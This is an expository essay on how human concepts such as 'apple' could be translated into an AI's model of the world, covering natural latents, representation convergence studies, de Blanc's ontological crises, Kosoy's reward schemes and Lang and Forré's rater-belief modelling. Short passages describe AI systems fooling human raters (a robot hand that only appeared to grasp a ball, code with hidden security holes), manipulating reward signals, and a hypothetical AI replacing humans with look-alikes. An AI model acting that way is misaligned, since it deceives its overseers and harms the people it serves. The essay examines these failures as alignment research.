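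Wentworth used this old example in January 2025 to argue that most requests make sense only if the world contains certain patterns. He also describes a farmer who wants his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. Hens form a rough line in which each pecks the ones below her, so it is easy to say exactly what the farmer wants. If they pecked each other in circles, there would be no third place, and he would have to reorganise the flock or work out why he had wanted third place. In both examples, the request still makes sense if the pattern has a few exceptions.

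Apples form a cluster too. Something with the skin of an apple nearly always has the flesh, pips and DNA of one, while a wax apple only looks like one. This suggests preferring candidate concepts that match patterns any capable observer would find. Like Lewis's rule, this approach favours natural concepts, but it judges them by what they help to predict rather than by how simply they can be defined in terms of physics.

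### When two minds must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give this idea a mathematical form. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. The models $M^A$ and $M^B$ agree about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^A] = P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^B]$$

But Alice and Bob may explain what they observe with different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. As Quine stressed, two theories can fit the same evidence and have little else in common. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure, without knowing which latent Bob uses, that her latent is a function of his. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of Alice's.

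The answer depends on two conditions. A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies *mediation* if the two observations are independent once its value is known:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\, P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies *redundancy* if either observation alone determines it, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents satisfy mediation, because a good model should explain why its observations are related.

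For example, suppose a packer tosses a fair coin and fills a crate with either red apples or green ones. The apples' sizes vary at random. Alice and Bob each model two apples from the crate, where $X_1$ is the colour and size of the first and $X_2$ is the colour and size of the second. Let $S$ be the colour the coin selected. Given $S$, the first apple provides no further information about the second, so $S$ satisfies mediation. Either apple reveals $S$, so $S$ also satisfies redundancy and is a natural latent.

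Now suppose Bob's latent is the crate's colour together with the size of the first apple. This is needlessly detailed, but it satisfies mediation, and Alice's $S$ is a function of it. If they swapped latents, the translation would fail, because the crate's colour doesn't determine the first apple's size.

The main theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. Suppose $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy. A short proof for two observations goes as follows:

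1. Fix the value of $\Lambda$. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent.
2. Anything computed from $X_1$ alone is therefore independent of anything computed from $X_2$ alone.
3. By redundancy, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ both equal $\Lambda'$.
4. So $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself, which is possible only if it has a single value.

Each value of $\Lambda$ therefore allows only one value of $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams, but the intuition is the same. Any information the two observations share must pass through $\Lambda$, and $\Lambda'$ consists entirely of shared information.

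So if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of whatever latent Bob uses. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how they label the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the whole first observation, $X_1$, as his latent. It satisfies mediation trivially, since $X_1$ can't vary with $X_2$ once $X_1$ is known. The guarantee then requires Alice's latent to be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally use $X_2$, so her latent must also be a function of $X_2$. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

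### Noise, gas and coins

Exact redundancy is rare. Suppose that the second apple has the wrong colour for its crate 10% of the time. Someone who sees only that apple is left with some uncertainty about $S$, which we can measure in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

$$H(S \mid X_2) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

So redundancy fails by almost half a bit, and if Bob's latent is the second apple's colour, it no longer determines Alice's $S$.

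The theorem has an approximate version for such cases. The uncertainty that remains about $\Lambda'$ once $\Lambda$ is known is at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measures how far the observations are from being independent given $\Lambda$, and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the larger of the two redundancy errors. In the crate example this gives 0.938 bits, which is nearly useless because there was only one bit of uncertainty to begin with. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0.469 bits, which is exactly the uncertainty that remains if Bob relies on the second apple.

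Larger observations greatly reduce the redundancy errors. If each apple independently has a 10% chance of being the wrong colour, and Alice and Bob look at nine apples from each half of the crate instead of one, each error falls to about 0.005 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations this way. In their example, someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. The bias is a much better natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls than over 1,000 separate rolls, because a single roll gives very little information about it.

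Temperature is the standard physical example of a natural latent. The observations are the positions and speeds of molecules in chunks of gas that are some distance apart, in a closed container where the gas has reached equilibrium. Any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Chaotic motion scrambles the other details, so distant chunks are approximately independent given the temperature. Someone who had never heard of temperature but could predict the gas well would therefore need some variable, or set of variables, from which we could calculate the temperature.

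In their numerical example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The two medians nearly always match, so the first median is nearly redundant, with an error of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the bias then determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The error comes almost entirely from coins that are nearly fair. About 6% of the possible biases lie within 0.03 of one half, and for those the median has close to 1 bit of uncertainty, which gives roughly $0.06 \times 1 = 0.06$ bits.

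The median isn't a natural latent, though, because it doesn't satisfy mediation. If Carol knows only that heads came up more often than tails, she can still learn a lot about the second batch from the first. If the first batch had 900 heads, the second is much more likely to have 900 than 600.

### What the theorem leaves open

There may be no exact natural latent. One exists only if some fact can be determined with certainty from either observation alone, and the observations are independent given that fact. In the crate with one unreliable apple, no fact about the crate meets both conditions. The two colours usually match but can come out in any combination, so the only fact that can be determined from either colour alone is one that never varies, and that can't explain why the colours usually match. In practice, the interesting natural latents are approximate.

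Which latents are natural also depends on what someone chooses to observe. Suppose the shopper looks at an object from the left and then from the right. "Looks like an apple" is close to a natural latent over these two views, since either view reveals it and it accounts for much of what they have in common. "Real apple" is further from being one. In the shopper's original 1,000 scenes, 90 held something that looked to her like an apple, and ten of those held wax. Knowing only that a scene is one of the 90 leaves about 0.503 bits of uncertainty about whether the object is a real apple, and a second view doesn't reduce it.

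Now let the observations be two slices of the object. Either slice is enough to tell whether the object is fruit or wax, so "real apple" is redundant. But two slices of the same apple share much more, such as variety and ripeness, and a natural latent has to include everything they share. "Apple" is only a coarse summary of that latent, as are "Gala", "ripe fruit" and "apple or pear". The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines each of these summaries, because they are all redundant, but it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

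The same problem affects the literal translation, "she would judge this to be an apple". Suppose the two observations are what the shopper calls an object and whether she puts it in her basket for apples. Her judgement that it is an apple explains why these go together, and either one is good evidence of that judgement. The judgement is therefore close to a natural latent over her behaviour, and an AI that predicts shoppers well will probably contain a variable for it. So the fact that a concept is natural doesn't show whether it covers only what she meant or also things that would fool her.

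A natural latent needn't be important either. An earlier web post, also called *Natural Latents*, describes two people who agree on where to put the green lines in their pictures and otherwise paint whatever they like. The position of the green lines is a natural latent between the pictures, because it contains all the information in one that helps predict the other. But the pattern is arbitrary and matters only to someone interested in those two pictures.

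Everyday categories are harder to fit into the scheme than gases. *Natural Latents* first treats "dog" as the information that individual dogs share, but one dog may not reveal what dogs are like in general. As with the die, one can compare two large groups of dogs instead. But someone has to put the dogs into the groups, and a commenter on *Natural Latents* objects that this is circular, because it starts from the conclusion that dogs are a kind of thing. The commenter prefers the history of thermodynamics, in which people first observed that heat moves things and only later arrived at a concept of entropy. Numbers are also hard to fit, because a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water make three objects, but no one of them carries any information about there being three.

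Wentworth has replied to worries about the choice of variables by pointing out that nearby things affect one another much more than distant things do. As a result, nobody's senses mix signals from five distant patches of space into one. This is a good reason to ignore contrived observations, but it doesn't resolve the apple example, because looking at the apple from two sides and cutting two slices from it are both ordinary ways to observe it.

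The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the same observations. If Bob sees in infrared and Alice doesn't, they first have to find something they both predict. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that people would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

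### Do different minds converge?

The theorem doesn't show that people or AI systems use natural latents. The claim that they do is part of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which criticises the hypothesis, describes it as the view that some compact summaries of the world are natural, meaning that a wide variety of minds should come to use them.

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the observations are related, so a mind with limited memory or bandwidth should tend to store it. It is also the largest variable that each observation reveals, so a mind that can't rely on any one input should tend to track it. As everyday evidence, they note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies narrow down what a word could refer to before they hear it.

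*The Plan*, Wentworth's 2025 update on his research, calls arguments like the one about gas "territory-first", because they are mostly about the physical system and hardly mention a mind. It also describes a "mind-first" approach, which starts by training a neural network on data from the physical world. The largest body of evidence so far is mind-first, though most of it comes from researchers who were not testing natural latents.

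In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. They compared models trained on images with models trained on text, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model represented as most similar. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that the language model represented as most similar, then counted how many of these belonged to the ten images. More capable language models had more matches with vision models.

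The agreement was modest. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with one pair of models and got a score of 0.135, or between one and two matches in ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity favour large models even when there is nothing to find. Representations with many dimensions can look similar by accident when there are few samples. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models get more chances to score well. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the samples so that images no longer went with their captions, and measured how high the best score could then get by luck. Their calibrated score is

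$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

where $s$ is the original score, $s_{\max}$ the highest possible one and $\tau$ a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed. If the highest possible score is 1 and the threshold is 0.20, for example, an original score of 0.30 becomes 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure that counts shared neighbours. With more capable language models, the pairs were more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how close. Gröger and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker hypothesis, which they name after Aristotle, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods.

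Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the neighbourhoods are very similar. With only 1,024 items, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be much like it, and two models can agree simply because neither has anything better to choose from. So they kept the same queries and enlarged the set in which the models could look for neighbours:

| Neighbours compared | Agreement with 1,024 items | Agreement with 15 million items |
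|---|---|---|
| Nearest one | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Nearest ten | 0.135 | 0.008 |

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large sets, so a larger set alone doesn't make the measure collapse. Given a picture of a car, a vision model may pick another car at the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable only when the neighbourhood grew with the set so that it always included the nearest 1%. That is a coarse standard, roughly equivalent to comparing ten neighbours out of 1,024.

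Richer captions raised agreement between vision and language models, but the gain levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. In a test on photographs in labelled categories, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of that between vision models, on one measure of how models rank all the items by similarity. When Koepke and colleagues applied the same measure separately within each category, the figure was 77–85%, so the models share some fine structure and the split between coarse and fine isn't perfectly clean.

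It is also unclear whether agreement is still rising. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not follow the earlier trend linking scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning to agreement with vision models. The old trend line predicted the recent models' agreement less accurately than guessing their average would have. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think poor captions explain much of this. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed, human-written ones. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Skill at arithmetic word problems, however, did not correlate significantly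 with agreement.

With good captions, vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. This gives Herbst and colleagues a good reply to the claim that the trend has stopped. But they again looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result doesn't show that models agree about finer distinctions.

A harder test is to match the representations of two models without any examples of which items go together. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, using five datasets that included everyday photographs, environmental sounds, chest X-rays and CT scans. It worked for the photographs and failed on the other four datasets. Adding matched pairs helped a lot, and 200 pairs were enough for their method to beat an established model on CT scans. So the models may share a pattern that nobody can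 find without some examples of correct translations.

Two other papers suggest that asking whether models converge is too vague. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the competing measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so their disagreement is hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by listing all the criteria on which they agree. This seems sensible, but such a list doesn't show which criteria matter for translating a particular concept.

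For the shopper, the evidence is moderately encouraging about "apple". Vision and language models agree on broad categories, so they probably both group apples with other fruit. The evidence for convergence is weakest for finer distinctions, such as whether a printed apple belongs with the apples. The models also learned from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write, so they may agree partly because people had already divided the world into categories. A system that learned only from X-ray telescopes might divide it differently.

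Some concepts may be natural because people use them. Supermarkets label, price and shelve goods according to what people call apples, so anyone who wants to predict what supermarkets do needs that concept. An AI that learned it this way would know what shoppers currently count as an apple, which is useful but doesn't settle how they would classify a variety that no shop has sold yet.

The theory also has gaps. Wentworth has conceded that his earlier theorems applied only in infinite limits, and that he had not worked out how a mind would encode its abstractions. The 2025 theorems deal with the first gap by covering finite cases and small errors. He has also defended running few large experiments, arguing that it is easy to measure the wrong thing before the theory is right. That is reasonable for someone still looking for the right definitions, but it leaves the hypothesis without a direct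 test.

### Wentworth and Yudkowsky on alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts are probably "incredibly alien" and would not translate well into human ones. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth suggests that this accounts for most of the difference between their views. He thinks that if natural abstraction failed, a 99% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable. His argument, in reconstruction, is:

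1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals and are far more powerful than humanity.
2. If natural abstraction fails, human concepts have no faithful and robust translation into those systems' ontologies.
3. A system can pursue only goals that its own ontology can represent.
4. Its goals will therefore differ from anything people meant, even if it seems to follow their instructions.
5. A powerful enough system will optimise until the difference is fatal.

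For example, a system might aim to keep "humans" around but apply its own concept of a human. It might then replace people with something that fits this concept and requires fewer resources, but that no person would call human.

Wentworth says premise 2 is oversimplified. He expects the real difficulty would be that the translation is too long to instil without great precision. If natural abstraction holds, most human concepts have a reasonably short translation, and many technical approaches to alignment become possible again. He puts the probability that Yudkowsky is right about this at about 10–20%.

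In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky takes a milder position than the one Wentworth attributes to him. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons help to predict the natural world. He expects less overlap with human concepts about what an agent can do, and much less with *reflective* concepts, which depend on how the mind using them works. He suggests that an AI that never experiences effort might lack the concept "easy to understand", and might instead sort things by which of seven kinds of method work on them. But he adds that this concept may be general enough to have a counterpart in the AI after all.

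When a reader asked for examples, one reply listed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Another reader disputed "marriage", because after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may say the couple were never married while someone else says they were. No one disputed "apple", so the disagreement between Wentworth and Yudkowsky probably matters less for requests to fetch fruit than for requests that involve what people find appealing or what they value.

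The experiments on vision and language models provide little evidence about those harder concepts. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly tested convergence in models that predict the effects of actions. But that is where Yudkowsky expects the overlap to start shrinking.

One commenter argues that an AI could learn even reflective human concepts from the outside, because they help to predict people. A teacher can better predict students' wrong answers to a mathematics problem if she knows the right one. Similarly, an AI could better predict how people struggle to describe their values if it knew what they were trying to describe. Another commenter replies that there may be no coherent thing they are trying to describe, so an AI could understand people perfectly and still be unable to give them what they think they want.

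Yudkowsky also worries that ordinary machine learning might fail to aim an AI at a concept even if the AI's ontology contains a good translation of it. Wentworth largely shares this worry and says his hopes mostly don't depend on that kind of training. Their disagreement is about whether the AI's ontology would contain a good translation.

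## Mapping a person's model of the world onto a better one

Suppose the shopper's AI has a far more detailed model of the world than she has. Instead of translating "apple", "ripe" and "table" one at a time, someone could match her whole model to the AI's. If a map $\phi$ sends each state $w$ in the AI's model to a state in hers, and $A$ is the set of her states in which there is an apple on the table, then the translation of "there is an apple on the table" is

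$$T = \{\, w : \phi(w) \in A \,\}$$

People have to choose a map only once, because the same map translates every other concept defined on the person's model. The resulting translation doesn't have to be the literal one, because her model can have separate states for real apples and good wax ones even though they look the same to her. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents guarantees that some variables have counterparts when two models make the same predictions. But here the AI's model predicts better than hers, and someone still has to construct the map.

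### When a better model leaves out what someone values

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so it is no longer obvious which states meet its goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. People can have these crises too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes them as cases where things we value turn out not to be part of "better" models of the world.

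An agent that values only its own inputs avoids the problem, because its inputs stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for what the agent's builders care about, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Most people reject the literal translation for much the same reason.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), another proposal from the same year, keeps the goal as a description. The agent first learns a model, then searches it for a variable that fits the description. In a toy case it finds the right variable, and a proof shows that it won't tamper with its own observations. But a description such as "John Smith is healthy" may fit no variable in the learned model. Comparing whole models can help, because a concept that matches no single variable may still match a set of states.

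### De Blanc's map

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. The old model has a utility function $U$ that rates each of its states.

The map $\phi$ runs from new states to old ones and may be uncertain. For each new state $s$ it gives a probability $\phi(t \mid s)$ for every old state $t$. Composing $U$ with the map gives a utility function for the new model:

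$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U(t)$$

For example, suppose the shopper's old model has a state "apple", worth 1, and a state "no apple", worth 0. The new model also has a state for a printed apple, which the map sends to "apple" with probability 0.75 and to "no apple" with probability 0.25. The printed apple's utility is $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.75$. An agent with this utility function would be indifferent between a printed apple and a 75% chance of a real one. That may be a sensible compromise, but the 0.75 doesn't represent uncertainty about any fact, since the new model already includes how the printer made the apple.

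To choose the map, de Blanc starts from the idea that two models of the same reality should resemble each other. If the models differ only in the names of their states, the map should match the states exactly, and if they are nearly identical apart from those names, the match should be nearly exact. The map may depend only on the models' structure, not on what the states are called.

He also introduces a second map, from old states to new ones, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it may not be a true inverse. With both maps, either model can simulate the other. For example, to predict an action's effect in the new model, one can translate the starting state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate that result back. A good pair of maps makes these simulations as accurate as possible in both directions, and also makes the two models predict similar observations.

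He measures inaccuracy by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares a true probability distribution $P$ with an approximation $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log_2 \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. If $P$ is a fair coin and $Q$ gives heads a probability of 75%, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. The divergence is infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to something that can happen under $P$.

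Let $P^x$ hold a model's probabilities for the next state after action $x$, and let $S$ hold its probabilities for what the agent observes in each state. De Blanc chooses the two maps to minimise

$$\sum_x D(P^x_{\text{new}} \| \phi^{-1} P^x_{\text{old}}\, \phi) + D(S_{\text{new}} \| S_{\text{old}}\, \phi) + \sum_x D(P^x_{\text{old}} \| \phi P^x_{\text{new}}\, \phi^{-1}) + D(S_{\text{old}} \| S_{\text{new}}\, \phi^{-1})$$

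where each $D$ adds up the divergences for all the starting states. (The formula printed in his paper has an extra map in each observation term, but the sizes of the matrices then don't match. The version here follows his description in words.)

His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, found several maps that no small change would improve. The best of them was:

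| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end gets a utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, so the agent still goes to the right end. De Blanc thinks this is the intuitive answer, though he grants there is a weak case for stopping a step short, because the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

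The example is less reassuring with a different goal. Suppose the agent wanted to stand in place 3 of the old corridor, which is both third from the left and next to the right end. In the new corridor, the third place from the left is the middle one and gets 0.496, while place 4, next to the right end, gets 1. The agent would therefore go to place 4, although the original goal gave no reason to count from the right.

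De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the two end places of the five, but the middle one comes back as itself only 28% of the time, and otherwise nearly always as one of its neighbours.

He calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges that it applies only to finite models with the same actions and observations, and that it would take too much computation for large ones. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, models with different time steps, and agents whose sensors change. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

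### States that behave alike

De Blanc's formula measures success explicitly, and it handles wax apples better than simple agreement does. A real apple and a good wax one look the same, but the shopper's model predicts that they taste different. A map that swapped them would predict a waxy taste from real apples. If her model rules that out completely, the swapped map's divergence is infinite. The measure uses what would happen if she took a bite, so it can distinguish real apples from wax ones even if she never does.

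The mapping fails when two states differ in value but not in behaviour. Suppose the owner has her grandmother's diamond and an exact twin, one in the vault and the other in a drawer. She assigns a utility of 1 to the state with her grandmother's diamond in the vault and 0 to the state with the twin there. The camera shows the same picture in both states, and swapping the diamonds turns each state into the other.

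Suppose the new model has two states with exactly this structure. One map matches them correctly, and another swaps them. Both get a perfect score of zero, because swapping the states only changes the order in which the formula compares the same numbers. But under the swapped map, the AI would put the twin in the vault. Mapping each new state to a fifty-fifty mixture of the old ones would score worse, because the mixture discards the information about which diamond is where. So the measure requires the AI to keep the two diamonds distinct but doesn't determine which one the owner wants. This is because the measure ignores labels, and nothing else in these models distinguishes the diamonds.

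The formula also selects a best map when no map is good. If a man's model contains ghosts and the better model doesn't, the best map may send draughts to his ghost states, since both produce creaks at night. An AI that carried over his wish for happy ghosts would then try to arrange whatever draughts correspond to happy ghosts. A poor score would be a warning, but the method has no threshold for rejecting a map. Friedl and colleagues raise the same difficulty about honesty when they ask what would be an honest answer to a question about a variable that maps to nothing in the AI's model. The right response in such cases may depend on the person's own standards.

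A third weakness is that every state counts equally, however little anyone cares about it. If a model has a million states that differ only in the clouds and a handful that involve the diamond, errors about the clouds can dominate the score.

Other research compares models in ways that avoid this. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) discusses simplified models that preserve the best course of action, even if their predictions are otherwise inaccurate. Someone driving to a new address in a familiar town can leave out the bike paths because they don't affect the route. Under this criterion, the clouds would matter only if they affected what the owner should do. But judging which plan is best requires knowing what she wants, and the map was supposed to help establish what she wants in terms of the AI's model.

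*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) studies maps from a detailed causal model to a simpler one. The main requirement is that changing something in the simple model has effects consistent with those of the matching change in the detailed one. If the simple model predicts that heating a gas raises its pressure, then speeding up the molecules must do the same. De Blanc's formula has a similar requirement for actions, but also requires a map back into the detailed model. Not needing that second map is an advantage when a person's concepts leave out most of the detail. However, consistency doesn't settle which simple model to use. A model that groups wax apples with real ones could meet the requirement if it covered only how a fruit bowl looks to guests.

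Even a correct map carries over only the goals a person has stated. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) looks for subgoals that a user may leave out because the user and the AI understand the task differently. An example would be the hungry shopper's unstated wish for an apple that is fit to eat.

### Values defined on a vague model

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy attributes the problem of states that behave alike to how people assign value. Her *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* distinguishes two reasons why an agent may fail to perceive what it values. Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates money to prevent malaria in Africa and never sees the result, but someone could measure it. If she instead valued a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence made no difference to anything, no experiment could show whether it existed.

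The essay gives a small example of the second kind. An agent has two actions and two hypotheses about which action earns the reward, and it sees the same thing whatever it does. It can therefore never learn which action is best, even though nothing it does is irreversible.

As a remedy, Kosoy proposes giving value only to differences that some experiment could reveal. More exactly, she identifies a state with everything that would follow from it, for every way the agent might act. Any model of the environment assigns probabilities to those consequences, so a reward defined on them is defined in every ontology and needs no translation. She proves that for each such reward there is an experiment whose result equals the reward on average. Running the experiment may destroy something of value. In one of her examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look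 ruins them.

The remedy also restricts what anyone can value. If no experiment can distinguish a state from a coin toss between two others, its value must be the average of theirs. Kosoy doubts that rewards carried over by de Blanc's map would meet this condition. Under the remedy, the diamond's owner couldn't prefer her grandmother's diamond to the twin if nothing that could ever happen would reveal which one was in the vault, though she might reasonably reply that she does prefer it.

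Kosoy has also proposed a scheme that keeps values attached to hidden states. It starts with a fixed, deliberately vague model of the world. For each state and action, this *ontological model* gives a range of permitted probability distributions over what happens next, rather than a single one. The person's reward function $r$ is defined on the model's states.

Every detailed hypothesis about the world then comes with an *interpretation map* $\iota$, which sends each of its states to a state of the vague model. The map has to send the hypothesis's starting state to the vague model's starting state, and everything the hypothesis predicts must, once interpreted, fall within the permitted range. The reward for a detailed state $s$ is

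$$r(\iota(s))$$

As in de Blanc's method, values carry over by composition. But every hypothesis the agent considers has a map from the beginning, so nobody has to search for one after the agent changes its mind. This helps explain how people can value things described by a model that is partly wrong. On Kosoy's view, a person is a learner who starts with many hypotheses rather than committing to one detailed model, and the person's values are defined whichever hypothesis is true.

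The starting state helps distinguish the two diamonds. If the vague model starts with the grandmother's diamond in the vault, the interpretation map has to match that starting state, and it can then track the diamond through each exchange. De Blanc's formula doesn't use a starting state.

Printed apples are harder to interpret than wax ones. Suppose the shopper's vague model has two states, "apple" and "no apple", and one rule, that a bite of an apple tastes sweet or sour at least 95% of the time. A hypothesis under which wax apples count as apples would break the rule. But a printed apple tastes right, so two hypotheses with exactly the same physics can differ on whether it counts as an apple. They predict the same observations, so no evidence will ever favour one over the other. If the AI initially gives a 60% probability to the hypothesis under which it is an apple and 40% to the other,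 and values an apple at 1 and anything else at 0, it will value a printed apple at 0.6 for as long as only these two hypotheses remain.

Adding the rule that apples grow on trees would exclude printed apples. But each rule might turn out to be false, and then the true hypothesis would have no interpretation map. If an ancient shopper had made it a rule that apples contain the element earth, her values would be undefined in a world described by modern chemistry. With no rules at all, a hypothesis could interpret every state after the first as whatever the shopper likes best, and an AI that believed it would see no reason to do anything. So the scheme depends on someone finding the right degree of vagueness.

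For an AI to serve a person in this way, Kosoy thinks it should adopt her prior, meaning the probabilities she starts from, together with her values. Running the AI would then be rational from the person's point of view. Even if she already acts almost optimally by her own standards, Kosoy says the AI could do better because it has other senses and other means of acting, including a computer it can program, which lets it consider more hypotheses. Kosoy leaves several questions open, such as how well an agent can be expected to learn when some hypotheses can't be told apart by observation.

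### What a person thought she was rating

Neither scheme explains how an AI would find out what is in the person's head. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from a common training method in which an AI system learns to behave in ways that people rate highly. In an early experiment with this method, raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but got a good rating because it appeared to have grasped it. Lang and Forré propose treating each rating as a judgment of what the rater *believed* had happened. The good rating is then evidence that the rater likes grasping, and the system can learn to grasp.

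The same idea works for apples. Suppose the shopper rates three objects:

| Object | What she believes it is | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| Real apple | Real apple | +1 |
| Good wax apple | Real apple | +1 |
| Chipped wax apple | Wax apple | −1 |

A system that treats her ratings as ratings of the objects themselves assigns wax an average value of 0. A system that accounts for her beliefs assigns +1 to real apples and −1 to wax apples, including the good wax apple she rated +1. Without the chipped apple, it would have no evidence about how she values wax.

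In the general version, the person cares about a set of features. Let $\lambda_i(\xi)$ be how far feature $i$ is really present in a course of events $\xi$, and let $\epsilon_i(o)$ be how far she believes it is present when she observes $o$. If $R_i$ is how much she likes the feature, then the true value of the events and her rating are

$$G(\xi) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\, R_i \qquad\qquad F(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\, R_i$$

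Each feature therefore pairs a personal concept in $\epsilon$ with a universal concept in $\lambda$. A *human belief model* consists of the features, these two functions, and any already known restrictions on what she might like.

If the belief model is known, the ratings determine $G$ except for changes to $R$ that affect no rating. Lang and Forré call what the ratings leave undetermined the *ambiguity*, and call a model *complete* when there is none. A model is complete if the features of every possible course of events can be written as a weighted sum of feature combinations the person has believed she was seeing. In one of their examples, a child rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. Solving four equations gives her weights of −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons.

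In another example, a person rates computer code and never notices a security hole. Her ratings are consistent with her liking security holes, so a system could learn to put them in. Adding one program in which she does notice the hole removes the ambiguity, even if she still misses the hole in another. She can make mistakes, as long as she sometimes detects each kind of problem and the system knows what she believed each time.

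No one has a complete list of a person's features, so Lang and Forré ask when an AI's own features could replace them. A *linear ontology translation* is a linear function $\Psi$ that turns the AI's description of any course of events, $\hat\lambda(\xi)$, into the person's:

$$\Psi(\hat\lambda(\xi)) = \lambda(\xi)$$

Each of the person's features is a fixed weighted sum of the AI's features. If the AI has separate features for tree-grown, printed and wax apples, then the person's feature "apple" could translate to "tree-grown plus printed" or to "tree-grown" alone.

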